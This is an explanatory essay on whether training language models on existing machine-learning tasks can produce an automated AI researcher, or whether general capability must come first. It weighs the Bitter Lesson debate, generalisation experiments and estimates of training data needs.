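# Can AI research be automated by training on existing machine-learning tasks, or is general capability needed first?

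## What would it mean to train an AI to do AI research?

AI research means making AI systems better by choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI agents (language models that use tools such as a code editor and a command line) now do a growing share, and some companies want systems that can do the whole job. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. By September 2026, the company judged that it already had a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

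Suppose a company has a strong language model and a thousand machine-learning engineering tasks taken from competitions, published papers and contests in training speed. Each is a set problem with data, a time limit and a numerical score. The model practises until its scores stop rising. Does the company now have an AI researcher, or only a very good solver of set problems? A thousand tasks is a realistic number. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at which an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice tasks for future models.

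The narrow route is to train a model mainly on existing machine-learning tasks, and its supporters expect the model to learn to do research from this practice. The general route is to train a broadly capable model first, then direct it to AI research with instructions, tools or a little further training.

### How a model learns from text and from practice

In a simple machine-learning task, an AI might get 10,000 photographs of tomato leaves, each labelled with the disease it shows, and have two hours and one graphics chip to train a program that recognises the diseases. The score is the share of 2,000 hidden photographs that the program labels correctly.

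A language model's training begins long before this exercise, with pretraining, the first and broadest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across very large amounts of text and other data. If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average error. Pretraining isn't aimed at classifying tomato leaves, but the text includes tutorials on image recognition, forum threads about crashed training runs and papers on plant disease. A model that predicts all this well has learned a good deal about how image-recognition programs work.

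OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* treats pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and later training as a way of drawing them out. Average error on the company's main test dataset fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to below 0.8 for recent models. These recent models also show striking new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. This account fits the view that general capability must come first, but it is hard to test because almost any skill that appears after later training can be described as already latent.

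Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Engineers might collect 500 records of skilled people working on image problems and train the model to predict each next step. The model would then tend to work as those people did, for instance by holding back some labelled photographs to check its own work. This kind of learning depends on having good work to copy.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. The model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Suppose the model tries the leaf exercise four times and scores 0.71, 0.74, 0.75 and 0.88. The attempts differ because the model picks its steps partly at random. One common method subtracts the group's average, here 0.77, from each score *r* to give the attempt a weight, *A* = *r* − 0.77. The weights are −0.06, −0.03, −0.02 and +0.11.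 Training then adjusts the parameters to make the steps of the 0.88 attempt more likely and the steps of the others less likely, in proportion to the weights. If the best attempt began from an image network already trained on ordinary photographs, the model will start that way more and more often, even though no one showed it this approach.

The leaf score is a verifiable reward, meaning a program can compute it without human judgement. Together, the data, tools, sealed-off computer, clock and automatic grader form a training environment, a simulated workplace where the model can practise thousands of times. The same package is a benchmark when engineers use it only to measure a model, without updating it, so work on testing models that do AI research overlaps heavily with work on training them.

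A higher score on the leaf task is of little use to an AI company by itself. The company wants transfer, which is improvement on tasks the model did not train on. Engineers check for transfer with held-out tasks, which they keep out of training. Recognising birds from recordings would test transfer to a fairly similar task. A much more distant test would be deciding whether a team should spend its next six months on image recognition, which is closer to what a research leader does.

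### What the job consists of

AI research can be roughly divided into two parts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research, where engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Toner and colleagues similarly distinguish the tasks of research engineers from those of research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power.

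Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has made a much more detailed list. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists includes items as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a taxonomy of more than sixty AI R&D tasks in six categories. The table shows each category, OpenAI's short description of it, and its part in the leaf exercise.

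| Category | Work it covers | In the leaf exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | The exercise's author has already chosen the problem |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The model picks a method, probably a familiar one |
| Build | Code and datasets | The model writes the code; the data come ready-made |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | A few short runs on one chip |
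| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | The model reads its trial results; the grader settles the outcome |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Nothing |

Most of the practice falls under Build. Inside a company, Run covers much more than the practice does, even though it sounds like a natural fit. Epoch AI divides Run into monitoring runs in progress and fixing them when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that answers users stable.

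Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person still does most of it. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective. Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging* that Anthropic used this scale in August 2026 and put 26% of its AI research at level 4 and none at level 5, where a system would find a problem, decide how to solve it, and build, test and deploy the solution without a person.

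A full AI researcher doesn't have to reach level 5 on every line. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to do some human tasks, such as writing a memo of key takeaways, if they can share results in another way. It also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research, which a list of human tasks would not include.

### What scored problems cover

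Making training faster is one part of AI research that already has a good measure of success. In the NanoGPT contest, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that full-scale models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 have used the Muon optimizer, a contest contribution that changes how training updates a model's parameters. METR also warns that what helps the contest's 124-million-parameter model may differ from what matters in a model with more than 100 billion parameters.

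Reproducing earlier results is another such task. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on one benchmark of this kind in 2024 and had nearly saturated it fifteen months later. Short, self-contained experiments have scores too. An older set of these from METR has seven research environments, and 61 human experts made 71 attempts at them under the same conditions as the AI agents, which allows a direct comparison.

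No comparable test exists for setting a research direction. Toner and colleagues divide the skills of AI research into four levels: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two. That may be slightly too strict for ideation, since their example of a possible test is finding ways to lower another model's training error, and the NanoGPT contest comes close to that. The lack of benchmarks is clearer for strategy.

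Large-scale training is a less obvious omission. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and asked which tests would show that AI could do it. They suggested tests for most areas, but none offered a concrete test for organising a training run across many machines. Two of them stressed that this work is important. Published research documents it poorly, and companies with large computing budgets depend on it. Epoch AI adds the example of coordinating five projects at once in a codebase of a million lines, with no clear criterion for success.

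These tasks share what Toner and colleagues call messiness: they are imprecisely specified, require a lot of context, involve other people or changing systems, and make success hard to measure. Test designers prefer cleaner tasks because they are easier to specify and grade. As a result, METR (2026) finds only a few high-quality benchmarks for improving training algorithms, and considers their problems often unlike the research at leading companies.

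AI does better at some tasks without scores than at some tasks with them. Owen's interviewees in 2024 expected writing and debugging code to be easier to automate than analysing results. But according to OpenAI's internal figures for August to October 2026, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 58% of analysis tasks on their own and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and may give them only the simpler pieces of analysis. Still, the figures are some evidence against the idea that a model becomes useful only where good scores exist. How much they count against the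 narrow route depends on which tasks OpenAI's models were trained on, which outsiders do not know.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People disagree about narrow training partly because they mean different things by "narrow". Most literally, it means training a network from scratch on machine-learning tasks and nothing else. The leaf exercise shows why this fails. A network that has not been trained on language cannot follow the instructions or write a working line of code, so all four attempts score zero. The average is then also zero, so every weight *A* is zero and reinforcement learning does not make any of the attempts more likely.

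Training from scratch can work when engineers narrow the problem. Owen describes AutoML, software that automates well-defined steps such as choosing a model and tuning its settings, and notes that reinforcement learning has helped it search for better network designs. In such a search, a person has defined the options beforehand, and even a random choice usually gives a network that runs and gets some score. This usefully automates a step in research, but almost nobody defends training from scratch as the way to build an AI that can do a researcher's whole job.

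"Narrow" can also mean taking a broadly pretrained model and training it on machine-learning tasks with reinforcement learning. This is the version of the narrow route that people defend. The model keeps its language, its coding ability and its knowledge of the published literature, and defenders claim that enough practice on scored tasks will teach it what it still lacks, including the judgement that no score measures directly.

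Training an AI to do AI research may also mean training it on a broad mix of tasks, with extra weight on coding, research and other skills that the company's own researchers use. The mix also includes mathematics, writing, office work and much else. People who think general capability is needed first can easily accept this plan, because it still relies on broad ability for the messy parts of the job.

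The unresolved dispute is between practice on top of pretraining and the weighted mix, and it is partly a matter of degree. In principle, an experiment could separate them by doubling a pretrained model's supply of machine-learning tasks and changing nothing else. If the narrow route works, the model should improve at choosing experiments and running long projects, as well as at leaf exercises and similar tasks. On the rival view, the gains should stay close to the practised tasks, and the model should get better at the rest of research only when it improves broadly. Companies rarely change one ingredient at a time, though, so their finished models give only indirect evidence.

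### Route and order

Whether general capability must come "first" combines two questions. One is which training would produce an AI that can do AI research. The other is whether AI will take over AI research before other work, such as law or engineering outside computing.

Early automation of AI research would be weak evidence that narrow training caused it. A broadly trained model might automate AI research before anything else simply because AI companies apply it there first. Toner and colleagues give reasons to expect this: the companies' researchers know their models' strengths and weaknesses, and the companies can collect data on their own research far more easily than on other industries. Narrow training might also turn out to be necessary without AI research being automated first, because building good environments for the messy tasks might take so long that ordinary models transform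 much office work in the meantime.

However, the route affects how soon the rest of the economy changes. Toner and colleagues observe that a system that can do AI research may be narrowly optimised for it or generally capable. If it can learn new fields from little data, the effects could spread through the economy soon after AI companies automate their own work. If it needs new data and trial and error in each field, the effects will take longer to spread, which would give governments some time to respond.

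This question matters to forecasters because many of them expect full automation of AI research to speed up AI progress enormously, and predict when it will happen largely by extending trends in things that are easy to measure. Rising scores on machine-learning tasks are a fair guide to how close automation is if practice on such tasks is enough to produce an AI researcher. Otherwise, scores can keep rising while people still have to do the work that limits progress. For example, if the steps of research had to be done one after another, and AI did 80% of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only five times faster.

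## What does the bitter lesson say, and why do both sides claim it?

Because clean experiments on the two routes are rare, people on both sides argue from the history of AI, and they usually cite the same short essay, Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. His essay concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which use growing amounts of computation eventually far outperform methods built on human knowledge of a field. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, describes the essay as almost biblical among people who build large language models. They routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it improves with more computation, without other changes.

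### Sutton's argument

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers plan as if they will always have the amount they have now, which would make adding their own knowledge of the problem one of the few ways to get a better result. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it does better.

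He describes a pattern in which researchers build their knowledge into a system. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying, but in the long run progress levels off and the built-in knowledge even hinders it. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Search means trying many possibilities and comparing them, as a chess program does when it looks ahead through moves and replies. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess. Search succeeded in Go about 20 years later, but learning also played a large part. Programs played against themselves and learned to estimate which positions lead to a win. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, an American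 defence research agency, some entrants programmed in facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Statistical models that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. Early computer vision programs were designed to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks instead build in only a few general assumptions, such as that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

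Sutton writes that knowledge and computation conflict in practice, though they don't have to, because time spent on one is taken from the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method until it can no longer make good use of more computation. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", so he advises building in only the methods for finding patterns and letting the system find the patterns itself.

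Chess supports Sutton's argument less neatly than he suggests. In his notes on the essay, the writer and scientist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, examined up to 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook about half credit for a line blocked by a pawn that might soon capture something, and was critical in the second game of the match. DeepMind's AlphaZero later mastered chess from the rules alone, as Sutton's pattern would predict. But Deep Blue was a hybrid of large-scale search and expert knowledge, and the version of the narrow route that people defend today is also a hybrid.

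### Why a collection of tasks can look like the old mistake

People have to choose which tasks, such as image classification, paper replication and speed contests, belong in a training collection for AI researchers. Supporters of the general route see this choice as building in human knowledge of what research looks like. They expect it to help early, as built-in knowledge always has, and then to stall. A reply to the LessWrong post *The bitter lesson is wrong* says that spending a lot of human time and knowledge on one specific problem is the sort of mistake Sutton warns against. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he calls training environments "human furnished playgrounds" for skills that people have prescribed.

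AI companies now pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they commission copies of websites, browsers and terminals for models to practise on. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) compares this practice with building expert systems, programs most popular in the 1980s, for which engineers questioned specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules. A plant disease program might have had the rule "if the spots have dark rings and the lowest leaves yellowed first, suspect early blight". Such a program could do well on the cases its engineers had thought of, but every new case needed another rule. Millidge thinks that covering every human skill this way would be slow and inordinately expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. The need for so much prepared material suggested to him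 that the models lack some core ability to learn, which made him expect general AI slightly later. He acknowledges that he is arguing from experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence.

His comparison fits fine-tuning on expert demonstrations better than it fits reinforcement learning. An expert system contains only what people wrote into it, but a model trained to raise its score can find methods nobody had in mind. In the leaf exercise, the model started from an image network trained on ordinary photographs without being told to.

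The comparison is much stronger for labour. Once all four attempts at the leaf exercise score 0.95, none of them beats the group's average, so the model learns nothing more from the task. Ten times the computation would not help until somebody supplied a harder task. A Go program that plays itself avoids this problem because its opponent improves as fast as it does. Some machine-learning tasks, such as contests in training speed, also avoid it, at least for a while, because they have no top score.

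Millidge also proposed a test of how much the choice of training material matters: train older and newer model designs on older and newer data, using the same amount of computation each time. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar experiment. The model designs ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the data ranged from a 2019 collection of web pages linked on Reddit to heavily filtered collections from 2025. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, although the article warns against concluding that work on the models mattered little. This counts against the view that choosing training material is a distraction, but it doesn't show that people must do the choosing. One of the newer filtering methods trains a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model, so part of the selection is already learned.

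Supporters of the general route have a further difficulty, because pretraining puts more human knowledge into a system than any task collection does. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he called them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. Supporters of the general route can answer that the text already exists and covers far more than a team of task designers would think of. That is a reasonable argument that pretraining data is broad and easy to obtain, but pretraining still relies on human knowledge.

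### Why a research score can look like search and learning

Supporters of the narrow route see the same training as a clear example of what Sutton recommends. The model searches through ways of training a network and learns from the measured results. More computation allows more attempts, so the approach passes the test Karpathy describes as long as the tasks leave room for improvement.

Rohan Pandey, who worked at OpenAI before joining the start-up Periodic Labs, writes in *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* (2025) that reinforcement learning lets a language model make steady progress on any problem where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Much of machine learning seems to fit this description. A researcher may take months to think of a better optimizer, but anyone can check it by training a model with it and measuring the error.

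However, Pandey doesn't conclude that companies should train on machine-learning tasks. He thinks people who hope AI will improve its own algorithms without end have forgotten the bitter lesson, because computing power limits research and a few agents running pretraining experiments will soon use up the available chips. He would rather have AI increase the supply of computation and energy, which depends on discoveries in the physical sciences. His example is the search for a superconductor that works at high temperatures. A language model with extra training in condensed-matter physics proposes a material. Then either a simulation quickly estimates the material's critical temperature, below which it conducts electricity without resistance, or robots make the material and measure it. The model is rewarded for a higher critical temperature. Periodic Labs is building a laboratory for this kind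 of work, so Pandey has a business reason to prefer it.

His essay therefore supports the narrow route's claim about the method but disputes its choice of target. It also shows that the phrase "easier to check" can hide how much computation a check takes. A grader can check a mathematical proof in seconds, but checking an idea about large-scale training may take a large training run. Pandey recalls that one OpenAI team was saturating all its environments every few weeks in early 2025. He describes this as a success, and it was, but it also meant the team kept needing new environments.

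The narrow reading agrees well with what Sutton wrote about search and learning, but the systems in his examples practise more or less the task people want them to do. A chess program, for instance, practises chess to get better at chess. An AI company wants its thousand tasks to stand in for research as a whole, and none of Sutton's examples shows a system learning a whole job by mastering stand-ins for it. When Patel asked him about MuZero, a DeepMind program that had to learn each game separately, Sutton replied that its designers had never set out to build one agent for all the games. But he added that nothing in current training methods makes a network generalise well, and that when networks do, it is because researchers have adjusted them until they did. Sutton thus doubts the generalisation from training tasks to research that the narrow route most depends on.

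### A third reading: more and better environments

Mechanize, a company that builds and sells training environments, takes the lesson to be that handcrafted algorithms perform poorly and that the best ones come from applying massive computation to search and learning (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025, *How to fully automate software engineering*). The company concedes that reinforcement learning usually produces models that are very good at the tasks they practised and much worse at others. It attributes this to the data and sees no need for a new algorithm. Environments at the time offered few tools and little chance to work with other agents, and graders could not judge whether code would be easy to maintain. The company expects training in richer and more varied environments to produce general skill, much as pretraining did once it had enough text.

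On this reading, the general route's supporters are right to object to narrow tasks, and the solution is more practice. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, agree that making an entire training collection by hand would be impractical. They suggest having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification and checking the results against the original program's behaviour. Three weeks later, though, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, called experts' tacit knowledge the bottleneck and asked for a way to put it into AI systems. That is very close to what Sutton warns against. Mechanize could reply that its experts design the environment in which the model practises and leave the model to find the solutions.

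Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and business partner, would probably not accept this reply. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he asked who would produce the synthetic data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on vacation. If nobody would, human expertise limits the method, however much computation it uses. He thinks agents should learn from simulators they make themselves.

Researchers have begun to automate some of this work. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a program that generates practice tasks for agents using a computer's command line, without human labeling. It writes a task description, builds a sealed-off computer for it, writes tests for the finished work, and keeps the task only if a capable model can solve it. The last step ensures the tasks are possible, but it also discards any that are too hard for the model doing the checking. Other methods adjust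 the difficulty as the agent improves. According to *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), the environments they produce still depend on the agent used to measure difficulty and on the tasks the designers started with. On Javed's test, then, the engineers could leave these methods running on their own, but perhaps not for very long.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's post, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, thinks this dependence may be temporary. AI companies find out which useful skills their models lack, build environments for those skills and add them to the next training run, and AI is starting to take over parts of this process. If that continues, the supply of tasks will grow with computation. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, however, mostly dismisses the argument that better environments will push AI progress above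 its existing trend, although it considers that trend fast.

### What each side has to add

Sutton's essay is about knowledge that researchers build into their systems. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, the language researcher Anna Rogers (2026) notes that this leaves a large loophole for handcrafted training material. To her, choosing data to raise scores on particular benchmarks seems like a new version of the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, and it leaves many rare cases uncovered. But she also thinks language models need human knowledge, and she wants the field to reward the people who contribute it. Her argument is about language, where people are the only source of good data. It applies less well to experiments that return a measured result whether or not anyone knew the answer beforehand.

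If we take the essay literally, choosing a task doesn't count as building in knowledge. People chose Go, programmed its rules and defined winning, and Sutton still presents Go as a victory for general methods. Each reading needs a further premise, about how models learn, to get from his history to a conclusion about training AI researchers.

| Reading | Premise it adds | What would count against it |
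|---|---|---|
| General route | A set of tasks limits a learner much as built-in rules do, and new tasks keep costing human work | Practice on research tasks improves distant parts of research, or AI makes good new tasks by itself |
| Narrow route | Better scores on measurable tasks bring better judgement in the unmeasured parts of research | Scores keep rising while choice of experiments and handling of long projects stay the same |
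| Mechanize | Enough variety produces general skill, and variety can grow faster than the number of experts making it | Thousands of varied environments yield only a long list of separate skills |

These are claims about transfer and about the cost of making tasks. Chess and speech recognition provide little evidence on either.

### Is the lesson too vague to predict anything?

Nielsen objects that a claim about what "ultimately" works gives almost no guidance, because "ultimately" could mean 5 years, 20 or 100. Even if Sutton is right, built-in knowledge or a hybrid may be the best approach for the next decade. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence. He adds that human understanding still wins in some kinds of computing, such as factoring large whole numbers, where better algorithms have helped far more than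 faster chips. He treats the lesson as a heuristic and recommends finding out case by case whether it applies.

Sutton's defenders can point out that he does give a time scale. He says that massively more computation arrives in slightly longer than a typical research project. His claim can also be tested with a comparison. An AI company could freeze its thousand tasks, spend ten times as much computation practising on them, and measure the gains on research work it had kept out of training. If those gains soon stopped, while the same computation spent on broader training kept producing them, the prediction that follows from the general route's reading would be correct.

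This answers only part of the objection, because the short time scale is for the arrival of more computation, and general methods took much longer to win. They won at Go 20 years after they won at chess, and Sutton says that statistics and computation came to dominate language processing gradually, over decades. A company that wants an automated researcher by 2028 can use a method that would stop improving in 2035. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel borrows a comparison between human data and fossil fuels, which run out but were a necessary step towards later energy sources. AlphaGo first learned from human games and was superhuman at Go before AlphaZero did better without them.

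Some people defend training on researchers' tasks as a clumsy method that only has to work until it produces an AI researcher, whose many copies can then invent a better method. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds this very implausible, because systems without a child's basic ability to learn would have to solve a problem that has occupied people for the better part of a century. One reader replied that such systems would only have to speed up ordinary research, so that a remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3. They disagree about whether training on researchers' tasks would stop producing gains before or after the resulting systems could help find a better method. Sutton's history can't settle that, and he doesn't claim that it could. He told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of research and need not hold for the next 70.

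## Why might practice on existing tasks fail to produce a researcher?

People who expect training on researchers' tasks to stall don't need Sutton's history to make their case. They can argue from how models learn and from what researchers do, using four premises:

1. A model that practises in a small set of environments gains skills that fail outside that set.
2. Existing machine-learning tasks contain far too little practice to avoid this.
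3. Existing tasks come with a question and a score, but a researcher has to choose both.
4. Research takes broad abilities, and a system that has them could do most other jobs too.

They conclude that a company should build general capability first and expect that to produce an AI researcher. Much of the argument comes from people at Mechanize, which sells training environments, so it benefits when AI companies think they don't have enough good ones.

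### Skills that fail outside the training set

Barnett and colleagues compare today's reinforcement learning with the state of language models before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers then usually pretrained a model on text and fine-tuned it separately for each task, such as translating or answering questions about a passage. Brown, Mann and colleagues report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that good results typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. They tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, so its parameters stayed the same. They gave the model an instruction, usually followed by 10 to 100 worked examples, and it continued the text.

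Mechanize's essay claims that GPT-3 often outperformed carefully fine-tuned models. Brown and colleagues claimed only that GPT-3, when given examples in its prompt, was sometimes competitive with the best fine-tuned models and occasionally better. For instance, it matched the best of them on a set of trivia questions but did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3 also had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind, so it differed from them in more than the breadth of its training. Still, the analogy doesn't require GPT-3 to have beaten fine-tuned models on every task. One model did passable work on dozens of tasks that nobody had trained it for, and Barnett and colleagues expect something similar once companies use thousands of varied environments for reinforcement learning.

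Narrow practice can make skills brittle because it lets a model succeed by using shortcuts. If every exercise keeps its labelled data in the same folder, a model can learn to open that folder without ever learning to look for the data. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives an example from video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. Branwen argues that memorising is the easiest solution when there are few cases, but as the number grows, a general rule becomes simpler than memorising them all.

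Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how much practice in one environment improves performance in others. They trained separate copies of two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in each of five simulated settings: an online shop, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a household and a grid world. Each copy gained between 15 and 79 percentage points in the setting where it had practised, but the average gain in the four settings it had not seen was a little over 3 points.

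The results behind that average varied widely. Practice with the search engine raised the larger model's score in the online shop by 18 points, since both environments reward a well-chosen query. Practice in the grid world cut its shop score from 29 to 10. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to rely on the list. Adding a second environment did not always help. A model that practised in the crafting game scored 38 in the shop, but only 23 if it then practised in the grid world.

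Some brittleness can be reduced by training a model in a variety of harnesses. A harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and keeps a record of its earlier steps. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the practice tasks the same but made three versions of each of the harness's five parts, which gives 243 combinations. They trained models on 18 of these, then tested them on 18 others and on Claude Code, a commercial harness from Anthropic. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 22% before training, 30% after practice in one harness and 39% after practice in 18. On one set of office tasks in Claude Code, the model did slightly worse after practice in a single harness than it had before training. A company could therefore make its thousand machine-learning tasks more useful by varying the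 harness, without writing any new tasks.

Variety in the tasks also helps. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models of three sizes improved on unseen tool-use tasks as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase brought a smaller gain, which the paper describes as diminishing returns, but that increase also added fewer environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The smaller, more varied set led to better results in mathematics, which neither set covered.

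These experiments are good evidence that a model is brittle when it practises in only one environment or a few. But they all used fairly small models, and none used machine-learning tasks for practice. Practice on a thousand such tasks might prevent brittleness if the tasks differed enough. Competition tasks may not differ enough, because in most of them the model has to train another model on a given dataset and raise its score. A model could become excellent at tasks of this kind and learn little else.

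### Six years of practice or six thousand

To estimate how much practice reinforcement learning uses, Barnett and colleagues ask how long people would take to do the same problems. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They say it trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems and assume five minutes for each:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 6 years

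This is six years of work day and night. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 25.

Barnett and colleagues estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Using as much computation for reinforcement learning as the largest companies use for pretraining would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many. If the amount of practice grows in proportion, the model needs about 6,000 years of it, and they take 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude. They estimate that people would need tens of thousands of years to write the text on which GPT-3 trained.

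As an illustration, suppose a company collects 500 machine-learning tasks, and assume that a skilled person would need ten hours for each:

500 × 10 hours = 5,000 hours ≈ 0.6 years

This is a tenth of the practice that Barnett and colleagues attribute to R1, and about a ten-thousandth of 6,000 years. Reaching 6,000 years would take more than five million ten-hour tasks. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, benchmarks for agents typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, which is enough to measure a model but not to train one. Repeating those tasks thousands of times wouldn't make up for the shortage. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write*, Ege Erdil says a typical training run uses each task perhaps a couple of times, because models generalise poorly from too little variety.

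A company could try to buy the missing tasks. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) calculates that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. That budget is realistic, since Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. For five million tasks, $1 billion is about $200 each, which pays for roughly two hours of an engineer's time at Redwood Research's rates. That is very little for building and checking a ten-hour exercise, though engineers can produce similar tasks in batches. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* warns that tasks made this way are less varied and teach less per attempt, and predicts that AI companies will pay for quality instead. Mechanize sells carefully made tasks, so it has an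 interest in this prediction, but the prediction is consistent with the experiments on variety.

The figures for R1 are shakier than they look. Erdil had worked out the amount of computation in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by multiplying the number of training steps, the questions per step, the answers per question, the tokens per answer, the parameters in use and the operations per parameter:

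8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³

DeepSeek had not published the numbers of questions and answers, so Erdil took them from the company's earlier work and called this the biggest uncertainty in his calculation. A fuller version of DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says the first and main stage of reinforcement learning had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That is about 5 million answers, compared with the more than 500 million Erdil had assumed. At the same average answer length, his estimate of the computation falls to about 6 × 10²¹.

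The amount of practice also falls. DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, going through the collection 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions. These covered coding and logic as well as mathematics, and at five minutes each would take about two years. The figure of 600,000 may come from a later stage, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about that many worked solutions.

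With the corrected figures, Mechanize's method gives a far larger requirement. Computation increases 100,000 times, from 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁶ operations, so two years of practice would become 200,000 years. An estimate that changes this much when its figures are corrected is a poor guide to how many tasks a company needs. The method also assumes that the number of attempts per problem stays the same, and Barnett and colleagues say they don't know whether it will. If a model makes 160 attempts at each problem where R1 made 16, it uses ten times the computation on the same set of problems.

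A deeper problem with using the estimate against the narrow route is that it gives the amount of practice that would use up a budget as large as pretraining's, and producing an AI researcher could take much less. R1's results suggest that it could. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the first stage of reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Whether that practice came to two years or six, it was enough for strong mathematical reasoning because the model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. On this view, 0.6 years of practice on machine-learning tasks is modest but might be enough.

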